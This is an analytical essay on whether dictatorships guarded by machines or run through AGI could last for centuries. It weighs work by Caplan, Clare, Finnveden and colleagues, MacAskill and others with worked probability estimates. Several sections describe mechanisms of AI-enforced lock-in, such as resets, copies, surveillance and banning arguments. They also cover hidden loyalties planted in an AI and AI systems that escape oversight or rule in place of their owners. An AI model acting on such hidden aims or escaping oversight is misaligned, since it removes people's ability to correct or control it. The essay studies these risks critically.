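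Qaboos's forces had defeated the rebels by 1976, yet public services kept improving for decades. He may have cared about his subjects, or he may have feared another revolt. Within days of protests reaching Oman in February 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs. A ruler with autonomous military machines would have had less to fear from the protests, but it is hard to say how much of the previous thirty-five years of spending he would have cut.

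Generosity might also cost a ruler much less than it cost Oman. If AI made an economy a hundred times larger, giving everyone today's average income would take 1% of output. A ruler who cared about his people only slightly, or was only slightly afraid of them, might pay that. Drago and Laine reply that competition between states would discourage this, because a country that pays its people an income could fall behind one that spends everything on AI. At 1% the disadvantage looks small. If one country grows by 30% a year and its more generous rival by 29.7%, the rival's economy will be about 11% smaller after fifty years. That gap could matter between evenly matched enemies, but it would hardly force a ruler to let his people starve.

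The oil states are only a partial test of the argument, because their rulers still need soldiers, officials and foreign workers. Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect because it would replace those people too and, unlike oil, wouldn't run out. Oil rulers who expect their wells to run dry have a reason to educate their people for other work, but a ruler whose income came from AI would have no such reason.

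### Rulers who want subjects, and citizens who own machines

A ruler may want his people for reasons that have nothing to do with work. A nationalist wants a great nation, a religious ruler wants believers, and a vain one wants crowds. A totalitarian regime needs people to control. Nicolae Ceaușescu banned most abortions in 1966 to increase Romania's population, partly for national greatness but also because he wanted more workers.

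Motives like these make Drexler's extreme case less likely. They would do less to protect people's freedom, because a ruler who values his subjects as believers will punish those who stop believing. They also protect only the people he wants to keep. A nationalist might keep his own ethnic group and expel a minority he had tolerated mainly for its labour. His favoured subjects might have some leverage, since sincere support is worth more to him than forced support, but dictators have generally settled for forced support.

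Citizens could also own the machines. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. If all families held shares in the country's data centres, they would have an income without working, and the ruler would have to tax that income to get the money. In a country with independent courts, this could preserve much of the influence that people would otherwise lose with their jobs.

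Under a dictator, owning shares protects people less than having skills does. Workers can strike and withhold labour that only they can supply, but shareholders can't withhold a data centre that the ruler's machines are guarding. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and later broke up his oil company, Yukos. Small shareholders would be harder to imprison, but a decree could cancel all their shares on the same day.

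Payments from the state could solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. A government funded by taxing its people's work has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it collects the wealth from AI and hands some of it out, the people depend on the government instead, and it can cut off anyone who protests.

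Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the people at the top would stay in control. Competition with other states would push governments to let AI run more of their administration, and the decisions might become too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee. Elections could continue while even politicians had little influence over what the state did. A dictator might also lose control, because once he had replaced the officials who could check that his orders were carried out, he would have to trust AI to tell him whether it had followed them.

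### How far economies are from this

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires AI to keep advancing, even if only gradually, until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. If progress stopped after AI had taken over most office work but before robots could maintain a power station, a ruler would still need the people who maintain it.

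In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported no widespread displacement of American workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This early effect on a small group is far from making a government independent of its workforce, but it could grow in a way that employment figures miss at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A country that trained fewer young programmers or accountants would have fewer experienced ones ten years later, and would need AI more.

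Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of when labour's share of income could fall to 5%. He puts the world's total computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. In the model, labour's share would reach 5% only when computers had 19 times the capacity of all the brains, or about 1.5 million times what they have now. If computing capacity doubled every year, that would take about 21 years, or about 27 at the higher figure for the brain.

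These dates could be far too late, because the estimate of computing capacity is from 2023 and a program may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. They could also be too early, because physical work such as mending pipes requires robots as well as computers, and the robots have to be built.

Authoritarian countries also differ greatly in how close they are to meeting the conditions. China has more than 700 million workers and no income that could replace what they produce, but it makes many of its own robots and trains its own AI models. A small Gulf monarchy already has most of the income it would need and could buy the machines as soon as they worked. It would then depend on whoever supplied the chips, spare parts and software updates, and a foreign supplier could stop deliveries with less risk than a worker takes by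 going on strike.

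## Whether a regime guarded by machines could last for centuries

A ruler whose machines guard him and do his people's work could still lose power. He will die, his heirs may not share his aims, and a stronger country may defeat his own. Even small dangers like these can eventually end a regime, because it faces them every year.

A regime's hazard rate is the chance that it falls during a given year if it is still standing at the start. A regime with a rate of 5%, which is between the rates Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies and for military regimes, lasts 20 years on average. Suppose machines cut that rate by two thirds, which is a generous assumption because they can't stop a government from changing its own rules. The rate would fall to 1.67% and the average life would rise to 60 years, but the regime would still have only about a one in 20 million chance of lasting 1,000 years.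 For an even chance of lasting that long, the rate would have to be about 0.07%.

| Chance of falling each year | Average life | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | 1 in 5 million | practically never |
| 1.67% | 60 years | 19% | 0.6% | 1 in 20 million |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 0.07% | 1,400 years | 93% | 81% | 50% |

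These figures are illustrations, and they assume that the rate is known and never changes. If the rate is uncertain, the chance of lasting 1,000 years can depend mostly on the small chance that machines work extremely well. Suppose there is a 99% chance that machines cut the rate to 1.67% and a 1% chance that they cut it to 0.05%. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 0.6%, more than 100,000 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% case.

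### Why totalitarian states were short-lived

Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), concludes that totalitarian regimes were short-lived mostly by accident. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. His generals would have preferred a less aggressive foreign policy, so nobody forced the war on him. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died.

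Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, not because the system didn't work. Both regimes were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised the party faithful. His successors stopped discussion of Stalin's tyranny, but they grew old, and by 1985 it was hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead the country. The Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping began to dismantle Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death.

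Successors lost their faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior party members were the most likely to travel and find this out. A regime can shut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas from abroad and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this choice between openness and isolation the totalitarian dilemma.

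Isolation may prolong a regime only briefly, as it did in Albania. The country's dictator, Enver Hoxha, died in 1985, and his party lost power seven years later, soon after the other communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. North Korea's regime has lasted much longer by passing power from father to son twice. A reader of Caplan's Econlib post on the dilemma (2005) pointed to a worldwide trend towards dynasties. An heir whose safety depends on the system has a strong reason to keep it, whatever he has seen abroad, although a family can run out of capable heirs.

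Caplan himself says the evidence for this is thin, because the collapses in Eastern Europe were so closely connected that he counts them as basically one observation. His account also explains why totalitarian rule ends better than it explains why regimes fall. China's Communist Party is still in power half a century after Mao died. By Caplan's standard Deng ended totalitarianism, but he may also have saved the party. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian regimes have been quite durable and face only a mild form of the dilemma, because many of them make their people reasonably prosperous and have less to fear from comparison. A regime that can soften may therefore last longer than one that must stay totalitarian.

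### Obedient machines and the next leader

Caplan argues that better surveillance would not remove the main threat to a totalitarian regime. Better cameras would help to find dissidents, but a few thousand arrests a year were already enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid after Stalin. The main threat came from sceptics inside the party who kept quiet until they reached the top. If he is right, a machine force would not protect a regime from such people either.

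Loyal machines would obey such a sceptic as readily as they had obeyed the dictator before him. In 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him and halted his reforms. If he had had a machine force that obeyed only him, they would probably have failed, and the Soviet Union might have liberalised twenty years earlier. The plotters against Gorbachev in 1991 could not have used machines loyal to the president either. A machine force makes whoever controls it harder to remove, so each succession matters more, but a hard-liner is no more likely to win it.

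Caplan thought other technologies could solve the problem. Brain scans might reveal closet sceptics before they were promoted. Drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A regime could use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the party, or breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. But all of these would need people to run them, and whoever ran the brain scanner could decide who became the next leader.

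The simplest way for a regime to last for centuries would be to have a dictator who did not age. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, since most lose power to their rivals long before they would have died of old age. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao, however, would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them healthy.

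The two claims are compatible because how much a ruler gains from a longer life depends on how likely he is to lose office first. Suppose a ruler would otherwise die 25 years after taking power. If he has a 10% chance of losing office each year, he can expect about 9.3 years in power, and never ageing would add only about eight months. If machines cut that chance to 1%, he can expect 22 years with ageing and 100 without it. Life extension is worth little to most of today's dictators, but a great deal to one who is already safe from coups. A ruler who bought machines would therefore have a new reason to pay for medical research.

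Ageing may also matter more than it used to, because older dictators will need successors sooner. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He is still comparing explanations, including the possibility that dictators have become better at holding on to office.

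### What are the chances?

Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government forming at some point in the next thousand years and then surviving for at least a thousand more. He defended giving a number by saying it is clearer than the word "serious".

His estimate depends mostly on whether a world government forms, and has little to do with armies or police. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall during those thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. If the number could only stay the same or fall to one, an overall chance of 5% would imply that he saw about a one in five chance of a world state. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would raise his estimate to 10% if governments regulated it extensively, but lower it to 3% if parents were free to use it as they liked.

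*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written by Stephen Clare for 80,000 Hours in 2024, lists three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes so far: competition from other countries, resistance at home and the problem of succession. Advanced AI might weaken all three by giving one state a decisive military lead, finding and crushing opponents early, and pursuing a dictator's aims after he dies. An ordinary machine force would mainly help a regime suppress resistance at home.

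Clare describes four routes to permanent rule:

- A totalitarian government gets so far ahead that it can dominate the world.
- International institutions gain real power for good reasons and then drift into totalitarian hands.
- Someone in a democracy uses advanced AI to destroy its institutions and make himself a dictator.
- A totalitarian government locks in its rule over one large country, with technology that it may have bought or stolen.

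He then makes a rough calculation for the next hundred years or so. He gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, and a 25% chance that some leader or group will then try to use it this way. If they try, he gives them a 5% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrenching themselves. Multiplying the three gives a chance of permanent rule of about 0.3%, or one in 320.

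Clare's estimate of 0.3% per century is much closer to Caplan's 5% than it looks, because Caplan's figure covers a thousand years. Over that period, Clare's would add up to about 3%. The two estimates still describe somewhat different events, since Clare's routes include the loss of a single country and Caplan considered only a world government.

Clare is very unsure of his numbers and invites readers to change them. The 25% chance that anyone would try looks low, since he mentions several rulers who spent public money on trying to live longer, including Kim Il-sung, who received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. If technology were 90% likely to make permanent rule possible, someone were 90% likely to try, and the chance of success stayed at 5%, the combined probability would be about 4%.

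That last 5% also requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime would need to dominate the world but not to lock in its rule over one country. Clare himself suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future. A regime with good defences and a machine force might keep that control while its rivals remained as strong as before, so his calculation probably understates the chance of lock-in within a single country, the case that matters most for states like China or Russia. However, the regime would face those rivals for as long as it lasted.

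### Handing the regime to AI

Clare refers readers to *AGI and Lock-in* for the most extensive discussion of how a ruler could use AI to entrench himself. In it, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They assume that AGI can do every task, including the work of soldiers and mechanics, at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

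An institution first has to preserve its goal. Written rules do this badly, because their authors can't foresee every case. Nobody can ask the men who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal in a mind that can answer such questions. This mind could be an AI that had discussed difficult cases at length with the founders, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's brain.

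Since this mind would be digital, copies could protect it from decay. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong when someone checks it. If the institution keeps nine copies and trusts the majority, an error gets through only if at least five are wrong in the same way. The chance of that is about one in 80 million, and the institution can repair the faulty copies before the next check. Longer periods require little extra protection, because the hardware needed for each operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a million operations to a trillion would roughly double it. The copies have to be far apart, because a fire or a meteor would destroy every copy in one building.

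The institution also has to act on its goal, and Finnveden and colleagues are less confident that it could. AI developers can't yet reliably give an advanced system the goals they intend. But a dominant institution would only need to solve an easier version of this problem. Its AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people, and could be slow and expensive, because the institution could forbid anyone to build a better one.

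Even a system that began with the right goal might change as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its working systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For a difficult case, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the facts to each in a different order, and see whether they agreed. Other copies could supervise any system that needed long experience. If some argument kept changing the copies' loyalties, the institution could ban it. It could even halt progress in philosophy and technology, since a society that never changed would produce few new cases to judge.

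Lastly, the institution has to survive attacks and natural disasters. Natural disasters would be a minor problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of permanently destroying humanity or its civilisation. That is roughly one in a million per year, far below the 0.07% annual risk that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years. The worst volcanic eruptions and asteroid strikes kill mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

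People would be more dangerous, so the institution might watch them. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, giving everyone on Earth a full-time AI watcher would have cost about $88,000 per person a year, or $700 trillion, around seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the bill would drop to about $7 trillion after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building terrible weapons or a rival power.

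This last step applies only to an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. A dictator with rivals lacks that dominance, so for him the argument covers only preserving and pursuing his goals.

Finnveden and colleagues regard the first and third steps as solid and know of no credible objection that rules out the second. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not if no alien civilisation interferes, and would give it a probability of at least 20%.

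### Faithful copies of the wrong thing

Error correction protects an institution from random damage, but it would also preserve any mistake in the original. If an engineer had hidden a secret loyalty in the original mind, every reset would restore it and every new copy would share it. A majority vote among the copies would not help, because they would all have the same flaw, so the ruler would still depend on the people who inspected the original. Finnveden and colleagues are mainly unsure about hacking, and wonder whether a very centralised world would be open to attacks that a more divided one could survive.

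If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, they think AI systems would probably rule in the dictator's place, and they don't expect ordinary politics to resume. His subjects might be no freer after he lost power.

A ruler would also have to decide whether anyone could change the machines' goal. If he kept the right to amend it, a successor or an impostor who gained his authority could amend it too, and the regime would be no more stable than its leadership. If he gave up that right, he could not correct errors in his instructions or stop the machines from applying them in ways he hated. Dictators have mostly refused to bind themselves, because freedom from other people's rules is a large part of what they want. One might arrange for the goal to become unchangeable only when he died, but his ministers would then have good reason to sabotage the arrangement while he was alive, just as generals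 would have reason to sabotage an order for military robots before they arrived.

These objections don't rule out lasting rule by AI, but they suggest that it would require an unusual ruler, one who trusted his engineers enough to let them determine the regime's future and was vain enough to care what happened centuries after his death. Many rulers have been vain, but fewer have trusted their subordinates that much.

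### Buying time to buy more time

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill answers the objection that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods. He doesn't think a ruler would need to plan for eternity, because he expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that the means of permanent control could arrive within years or decades.

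Some of these means follow *AGI and Lock-in*, such as an AGI that enforces a constitution and consults stored copies of its original self. MacAskill adds that individual countries could do this even if no one dominated the world. He also imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. (It isn't obvious that they would get along. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, since each might pursue its own happiness.)

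MacAskill also gives the example of a regime that designs its citizens. Most new minds might be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences too. A dictator whose people had been made to love him would not need secret police. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than a population that secretly hates its rulers. Such a regime would use very little force, so armed machines might help establish it and then go almost unused.

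His most useful idea for judging machine forces is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can make itself very likely to survive for ten years might use that time to develop the means to survive for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Its rule could become permanent even if nobody knew at the start how to make it last a century.

If a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has a 48% chance of surviving seven periods. If the first period is ten years, the seven add up to 1,270 years. If the risk instead stayed at its level in the first ten years, about 1% a year, the regime's chance of lasting that long would be one in 650,000. Seen this way, a machine force only has to protect the regime until something better is available, not for a thousand years.

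No regime has yet managed to halve its risk of losing power again and again. A dictator's risk tends to fall after his first years in office, when he has got rid of his early rivals, but it then usually levels off and rises again as he grows old. MacAskill argues convincingly that each extension of power makes a ruler want the next one, but the ruler would also need the means to get it. Those means would have to come from AI research, which foreign rivals and domestic opponents could do too.

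MacAskill concedes that history so far has been full of upheaval, but he compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and still always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. But a roulette wheel stops because of friction, so MacAskill has to argue separately that something will slow history down. Technology drives a lot of political change, and that source of change would disappear once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented. That point may be very far off.

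MacAskill made a similar argument in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he compared the present to molten glass that may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the book's premises contentious: that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history shows a pattern of early flexibility followed by rigidity. The economist Robin Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean different things. Values might stop changing because a ruler prevented change, or because competition had left the most successful values everywhere. Only the first would make a particular dictatorship permanent. Competition would be more likely to destroy it, unless its values happened to win.

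MacAskill thinks lasting effects from events this century are only "reasonably likely", and he includes good ones, such as the survival of liberal values from the American constitution. So his argument supports the general idea that the future could become hard to change more than it supports the idea that a dictatorship could become permanent.

### Which dangers machines would leave

Extending the earlier example separates the effects of machine forces, AGI and foreign rivals. After machines had removed two thirds of the danger, the regime still had a 1.67% chance of falling each year. Suppose 1 percentage point comes from successors who reform or give away the system, 0.5 from foreign rivals, and 0.17 from everything else, including accidents, hackers and the ruler's own mistakes. The split is invented, but it reflects Caplan's view that succession is the largest problem.

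| What happens after the machine force is in place | Chance of falling each year | Average life | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.67% | 60 years | 1 in 20 million |
| Foreign rivals disappear | 1.17% | 86 years | 1 in 125,000 |
| AGI keeps the ruler's goals in force | 0.67% | 150 years | 1 in 800 |
| Both | 0.17% | 600 years | 19% |

Removing foreign rivals and solving the succession problem each help a regime much more when the other is already done, because over a thousand years any remaining danger is nearly certain to strike. Removing foreign rivals adds only 26 years to the average life of a regime that still depends on human successors, but 450 years to that of a regime that has solved its succession problem. Even with both improvements, the regime would have to cut the remaining small risks by more than half to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

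So armed machines by themselves could at most turn a regime that lasts decades into one that lasts a lifetime or two. Even that could mean two or three more generations living under a dictatorship. To last for many centuries, the regime would need something that kept its aims constant when its leaders changed. AGI is the only candidate in this literature that doesn't depend on remaking human beings or on keeping one man alive.

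Foreign rivals may be less of a threat than Caplan thought, at least to a regime that used AGI. He argued that rivals destroy totalitarian regimes by overtaking them and by setting an example that disillusions their officials. AI officials with stable goals would not be disillusioned by how people live in other countries. They might also do enough research to keep a closed country from falling behind.

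A regime might also hold off stronger rivals if defending territory were much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could give defenders a lasting advantage. Nuclear weapons already have some of this effect, since nobody has ever invaded a nuclear-armed country and overthrown its government. But MacAskill notes that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. This one would end if a rival learned to shoot down every missile or disable the command system, and rivals would have many chances to learn how over a thousand years.

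Several dictatorships could also share the world. Caplan points to Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three totalitarian states fight for ever. Their officials have no freer country to compare with their own, and each state has to keep up only with others that are as backward as itself. This arrangement would still be fragile, because a state that liberalised or a province that broke away would soon make the others look bad.

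### World government as a cure and a danger

Caplan considers a world government the most dangerous political development because it would have no foreign rivals. A totalitarian world state could close itself to new ideas and stagnate without being overtaken. Its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live any better.

Caplan thinks countries will form a world government peacefully and democratically or not at all, and that fear of a global catastrophe is one of the things most likely to persuade them. For instance, governments might first set up a powerful agency to deal with an environmental threat, then put pressure on the countries that stayed out. Because environmental rules affect most of the economy, the agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Once a single government existed, a radical movement could take it over, as such movements have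 taken over national governments. Caplan therefore warns people who want the world to unite against some threat that "unification itself is the greater threat". He repeated the warning in a post for Econlib (2008) when the book came out.

He estimates that a world government would raise the chance of a thousand-year tyranny from 0.1% to 25%. If such a tyranny were exactly as bad as the catastrophe the government was meant to prevent, the government would have to make that catastrophe about 25 percentage points less likely to break even. Few threats are thought to be that probable. But the 25% is a guess, and someone who put it at 2% would reach a very different conclusion about whether a world government is worth the risk to prevent a danger such as engineered pandemics.

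Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Bostrom also thought a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subdue the others. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard for a country to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. This disagreement matters more now than it did in 2008. If one country could get decisively ahead, a divided world would no longer be safe, and some shared control over AI might be the best defence against a tyrant.

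80,000 Hours takes both dangers seriously but says it doesn't know how to trade them off. It suggests that countries may need shared institutions to monitor advanced AI development, and that researchers should work out which risks states can handle alone. MacAskill favours something between a single power and a world state. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any one actor doing so, because its members could restrain one another if each kept the ability to leave. He also warned against trying to lock in today's best ideas for ever, because they may contain errors nobody can see yet.

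Governments could not agree even to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, so a common state is a long way off, and Caplan thought it would take centuries. The powers of any new international body are a more immediate question. Data-centre inspectors can report a violation, but they can't occupy a country. The United Nations has no army, and governments can call home the soldiers they send as its peacekeepers. If states gave an international body its own machine force so that it could act quickly, whoever gained control of the body would command a force that no country could withdraw.

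## Whether a regime without rivals would stagnate, and whether that would end it

A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could let its institutions, ideas and technology go almost unchanged for a long time. This political stagnation might help it last, because new ideas and inventions have often brought rulers down. It might also slowly ruin the regime, as officials forgot how to solve problems and engineers forgot how to repair the machines.

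### Why rulers block change

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains why some rulers oppose new technology, even though it usually makes a country richer and so gives them more to tax. New industries create rich businessmen and crowds of factory workers, and either group may push the old rulers out. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. They quote the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote that the Austro-Hungarian state saw railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Russia's tsars also opposed railways at first. They let industry grow after losing the Crimean War, and unrest in the new industrial cities led to the revolution of 1905.

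In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, and the citizens then decide whether to replace him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology would raise output by 20%. A ruler with no advantage over his challengers has a 50% chance of surviving if he adopts it and 30% if he doesn't, because the citizens want the extra income, so he adopts it. A ruler with a moderate advantage has a 70% chance if he adopts it and 90% if he blocks it. Adopting is worth 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 to him and blocking is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so he blocks it. A ruler who is certain to survive either way adopts it, because he gains the extra 20% without risking his position.

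So the rulers who block change are fairly safe but could still fall. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Britain's landowners, whom the House of Lords protected, let industry grow while Russian and Austrian elites resisted it. Foreign enemies also make blocking less attractive. If the moderately secure ruler has an 80% chance of escaping invasion with the new technology but only 67% without it, adopting is worth 0.67 and blocking 0.60.

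This counts against the idea that a ruler guarded by machines would choose stagnation. If the machines made him impossible to remove, he would have no reason to fear a new industry. A large machine force could also make change less dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that change helps a ruler's opponents partly because he no longer knows where to expect trouble. For example, a ruler with 100 battalions who knows that five of his twenty regions are rebellious can post 20 battalions in each of the five. After an upheaval, trouble could come from any region, so he has only five battalions for each. With 400 cheap machine battalions, he could post 20 in every region without needing to know which ones had changed.

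But no ruler is perfectly safe, and a small yearly risk matters more to a ruler who expects to live longer. Suppose a ruler has a 0.1% chance of falling each year, and a new technology would raise output by 20% but double that risk. If he has 30 years to live, the extra risk shortens his expected time in office by less than six months, and he should adopt the technology. If he never ages, it cuts his expected time in office from 1,000 years to 500, and he should block it. A regime that had solved the problem of succession would therefore have much more reason to choose stagnation than an ordinary dictator would, at least if it cared about the distant future.

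Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic adds that "avoid all change" is easier to follow in practice than a rule against only dangerous changes, because officials will misjudge which changes endanger the regime. Caplan mentions critics of Orwell who argue that photocopiers and fax machines weakened communist rule by helping people to organise and to learn about the outside world. An official approving a photocopier for his office would probably not have foreseen such an effect.

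### Stagnation without a lasting ruler

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in its own right. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he defines it as a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. This could happen if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, levelled off for good, or kept collapsing and recovering. In an earlier paper, he gave the example of a religious or ecological movement that took over the world and stopped technological progress.

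Stagnation is different from the lock-in of a ruler's goals. A dictator could fix his aims forever and still develop every technology that served them. Bostrom would put that future in another category, "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but uses it badly. Stagnation and lock-in can also occur together. For example, the institution imagined in *AGI and Lock-in* might halt research to protect its goals.

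A society can also stagnate while its ruling families change. A reader of Caplan's post for Econlib (2005) gave ancient Egypt as an example of a state that lasted for thousands of years because nothing outside pushed it to change. Egypt's religion, art and kingship changed remarkably slowly, but historians count about thirty dynasties in some 2,700 years, an average of roughly 90 years each, and foreign conquerors founded some of them.

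### Rival states and a closed country

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe grew rich because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. By his estimate, Rome at its height ruled about four in five Europeans, and no later state came close to that for long. Rival states competed for money, weapons and talent, and people whom one ruler turned away could try another. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage and went to Spain. China's admirals had no other Chinese court to ask when the Ming government ended its ocean voyages in the 1430s.

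Competition between states can't fully explain why Europe industrialised first, because India was also divided for much of its history and did not. Europe itself took more than a thousand years after the fall of Rome to industrialise. Scheidel's evidence also concerns growth more than survival. China's emperors ruled for about two thousand years without an industrial revolution, though under many dynasties. The comparison gives good reason to expect slower progress under a regime without rivals, but much less reason to expect the regime to collapse.

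Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, comes closest to a regime that deliberately avoided change. In the 1630s the government banned its subjects from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese. The only Europeans it still admitted were the Dutch, whom it soon confined to a small island at Nagasaki. Regional lords had to spend much of their time in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. The country had almost no wars for more than two centuries. Trade, cities and literacy all grew, but industry hardly did. On a scale that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce, where Britain in 1900 scores 100, Japan's industrialisation per person was 7 in both 1750 and 1860, while Britain's rose from 10 to 64.

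In 1853 Matthew Perry sailed an American squadron into the bay below the capital and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government had no navy that could resist steam warships, and it signed a treaty the following year. In 1868 lords from the south-west, who had bought modern weapons abroad, overthrew the government.

Acemoglu and Robinson use Japan as an example of a foreign threat that makes an elite accept industry. The threat did lead Japan to industrialise, but mostly under the government that replaced the shoguns. The last shoguns bought warships and hired foreign instructors, but by the time the threat was obvious, they were too far behind to catch up safely.

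Tokugawa Japan shows that a closed, slow-changing regime can last a long time, although one case can't show that closure was the reason. If monarchies ended at the recent rate of 2% a year, about one in 200 would last 265 years by luck alone, and the world has had a great many dynasties. We can learn more from how the regime fell, after Commodore Perry's American fleet forced it to open its ports and lords in the south-west rebelled. A world state would face no foreign powers, but any province with its own forces could still become a rival, as those lords did.

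### Decay from within

Outsiders may not be necessary, however. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that long periods of stability let interest groups such as cartels, trade unions and professional bodies accumulate. A group whose members earn 1% of the national income bears only about 1% of any loss it causes. If a rule gives the group $10 million and costs the country $500 million, its members gain $10 million and lose about $5 million, so they fight for the rule. Over decades, thousands of such rules make an economy slow to adopt anything new. Olson thought this helped explain why Britain grew slowly after 1945 while Germany and Japan, where defeat had destroyed many of these groups, grew fast.

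He later applied the idea to the Soviet Union. Factory managers had reason to help one another hide what their factories could produce, so that the planners would demand less. Stalin's purges kept breaking up these alliances, but the alliances grew under his successors, and the state gradually lost control of its own economy.

Acemoglu and Robinson object to theories of this kind on the grounds that a group strong enough to block an innovation could usually allow it and take a share of the gains. They argue that the group has reason to resist only if the innovation would also weaken its hold on power. Another weakness follows from Olson's own arithmetic. A ruler who takes 60% of national income bears 60% of each loss, so he has a strong reason to break up the groups that cause it. Soviet leaders had this reason too, but they couldn't see what the managers were hiding, whereas a ruler could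 see such losses if AI ran the factories and reported honestly.

Robin Hanson worries about decay under a world government, as well as about interest groups. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that large, complicated systems tend to decay as they are adapted. Programmers patch software repeatedly to meet new needs, until each change breaks something else and it is easier to write a new program. Companies and empires may decline in a similar way. The world as a whole keeps improving because younger rivals replace the old ones, but nothing could replace a single world government.

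If Hanson is right, a world government would get worse with age, but it might take a very long time to fall. A badly run company goes bankrupt because its customers leave for a better one, but a world state's subjects would have nowhere to go. The decline he describes also comes from repeated adaptation. A regime that avoided all change would need fewer patches, and one that ran on software could restore an old version from before the patches built up. It would still have to adapt when mines ran out, rivers moved or a new disease appeared.

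### Loyal advisers and bad decisions

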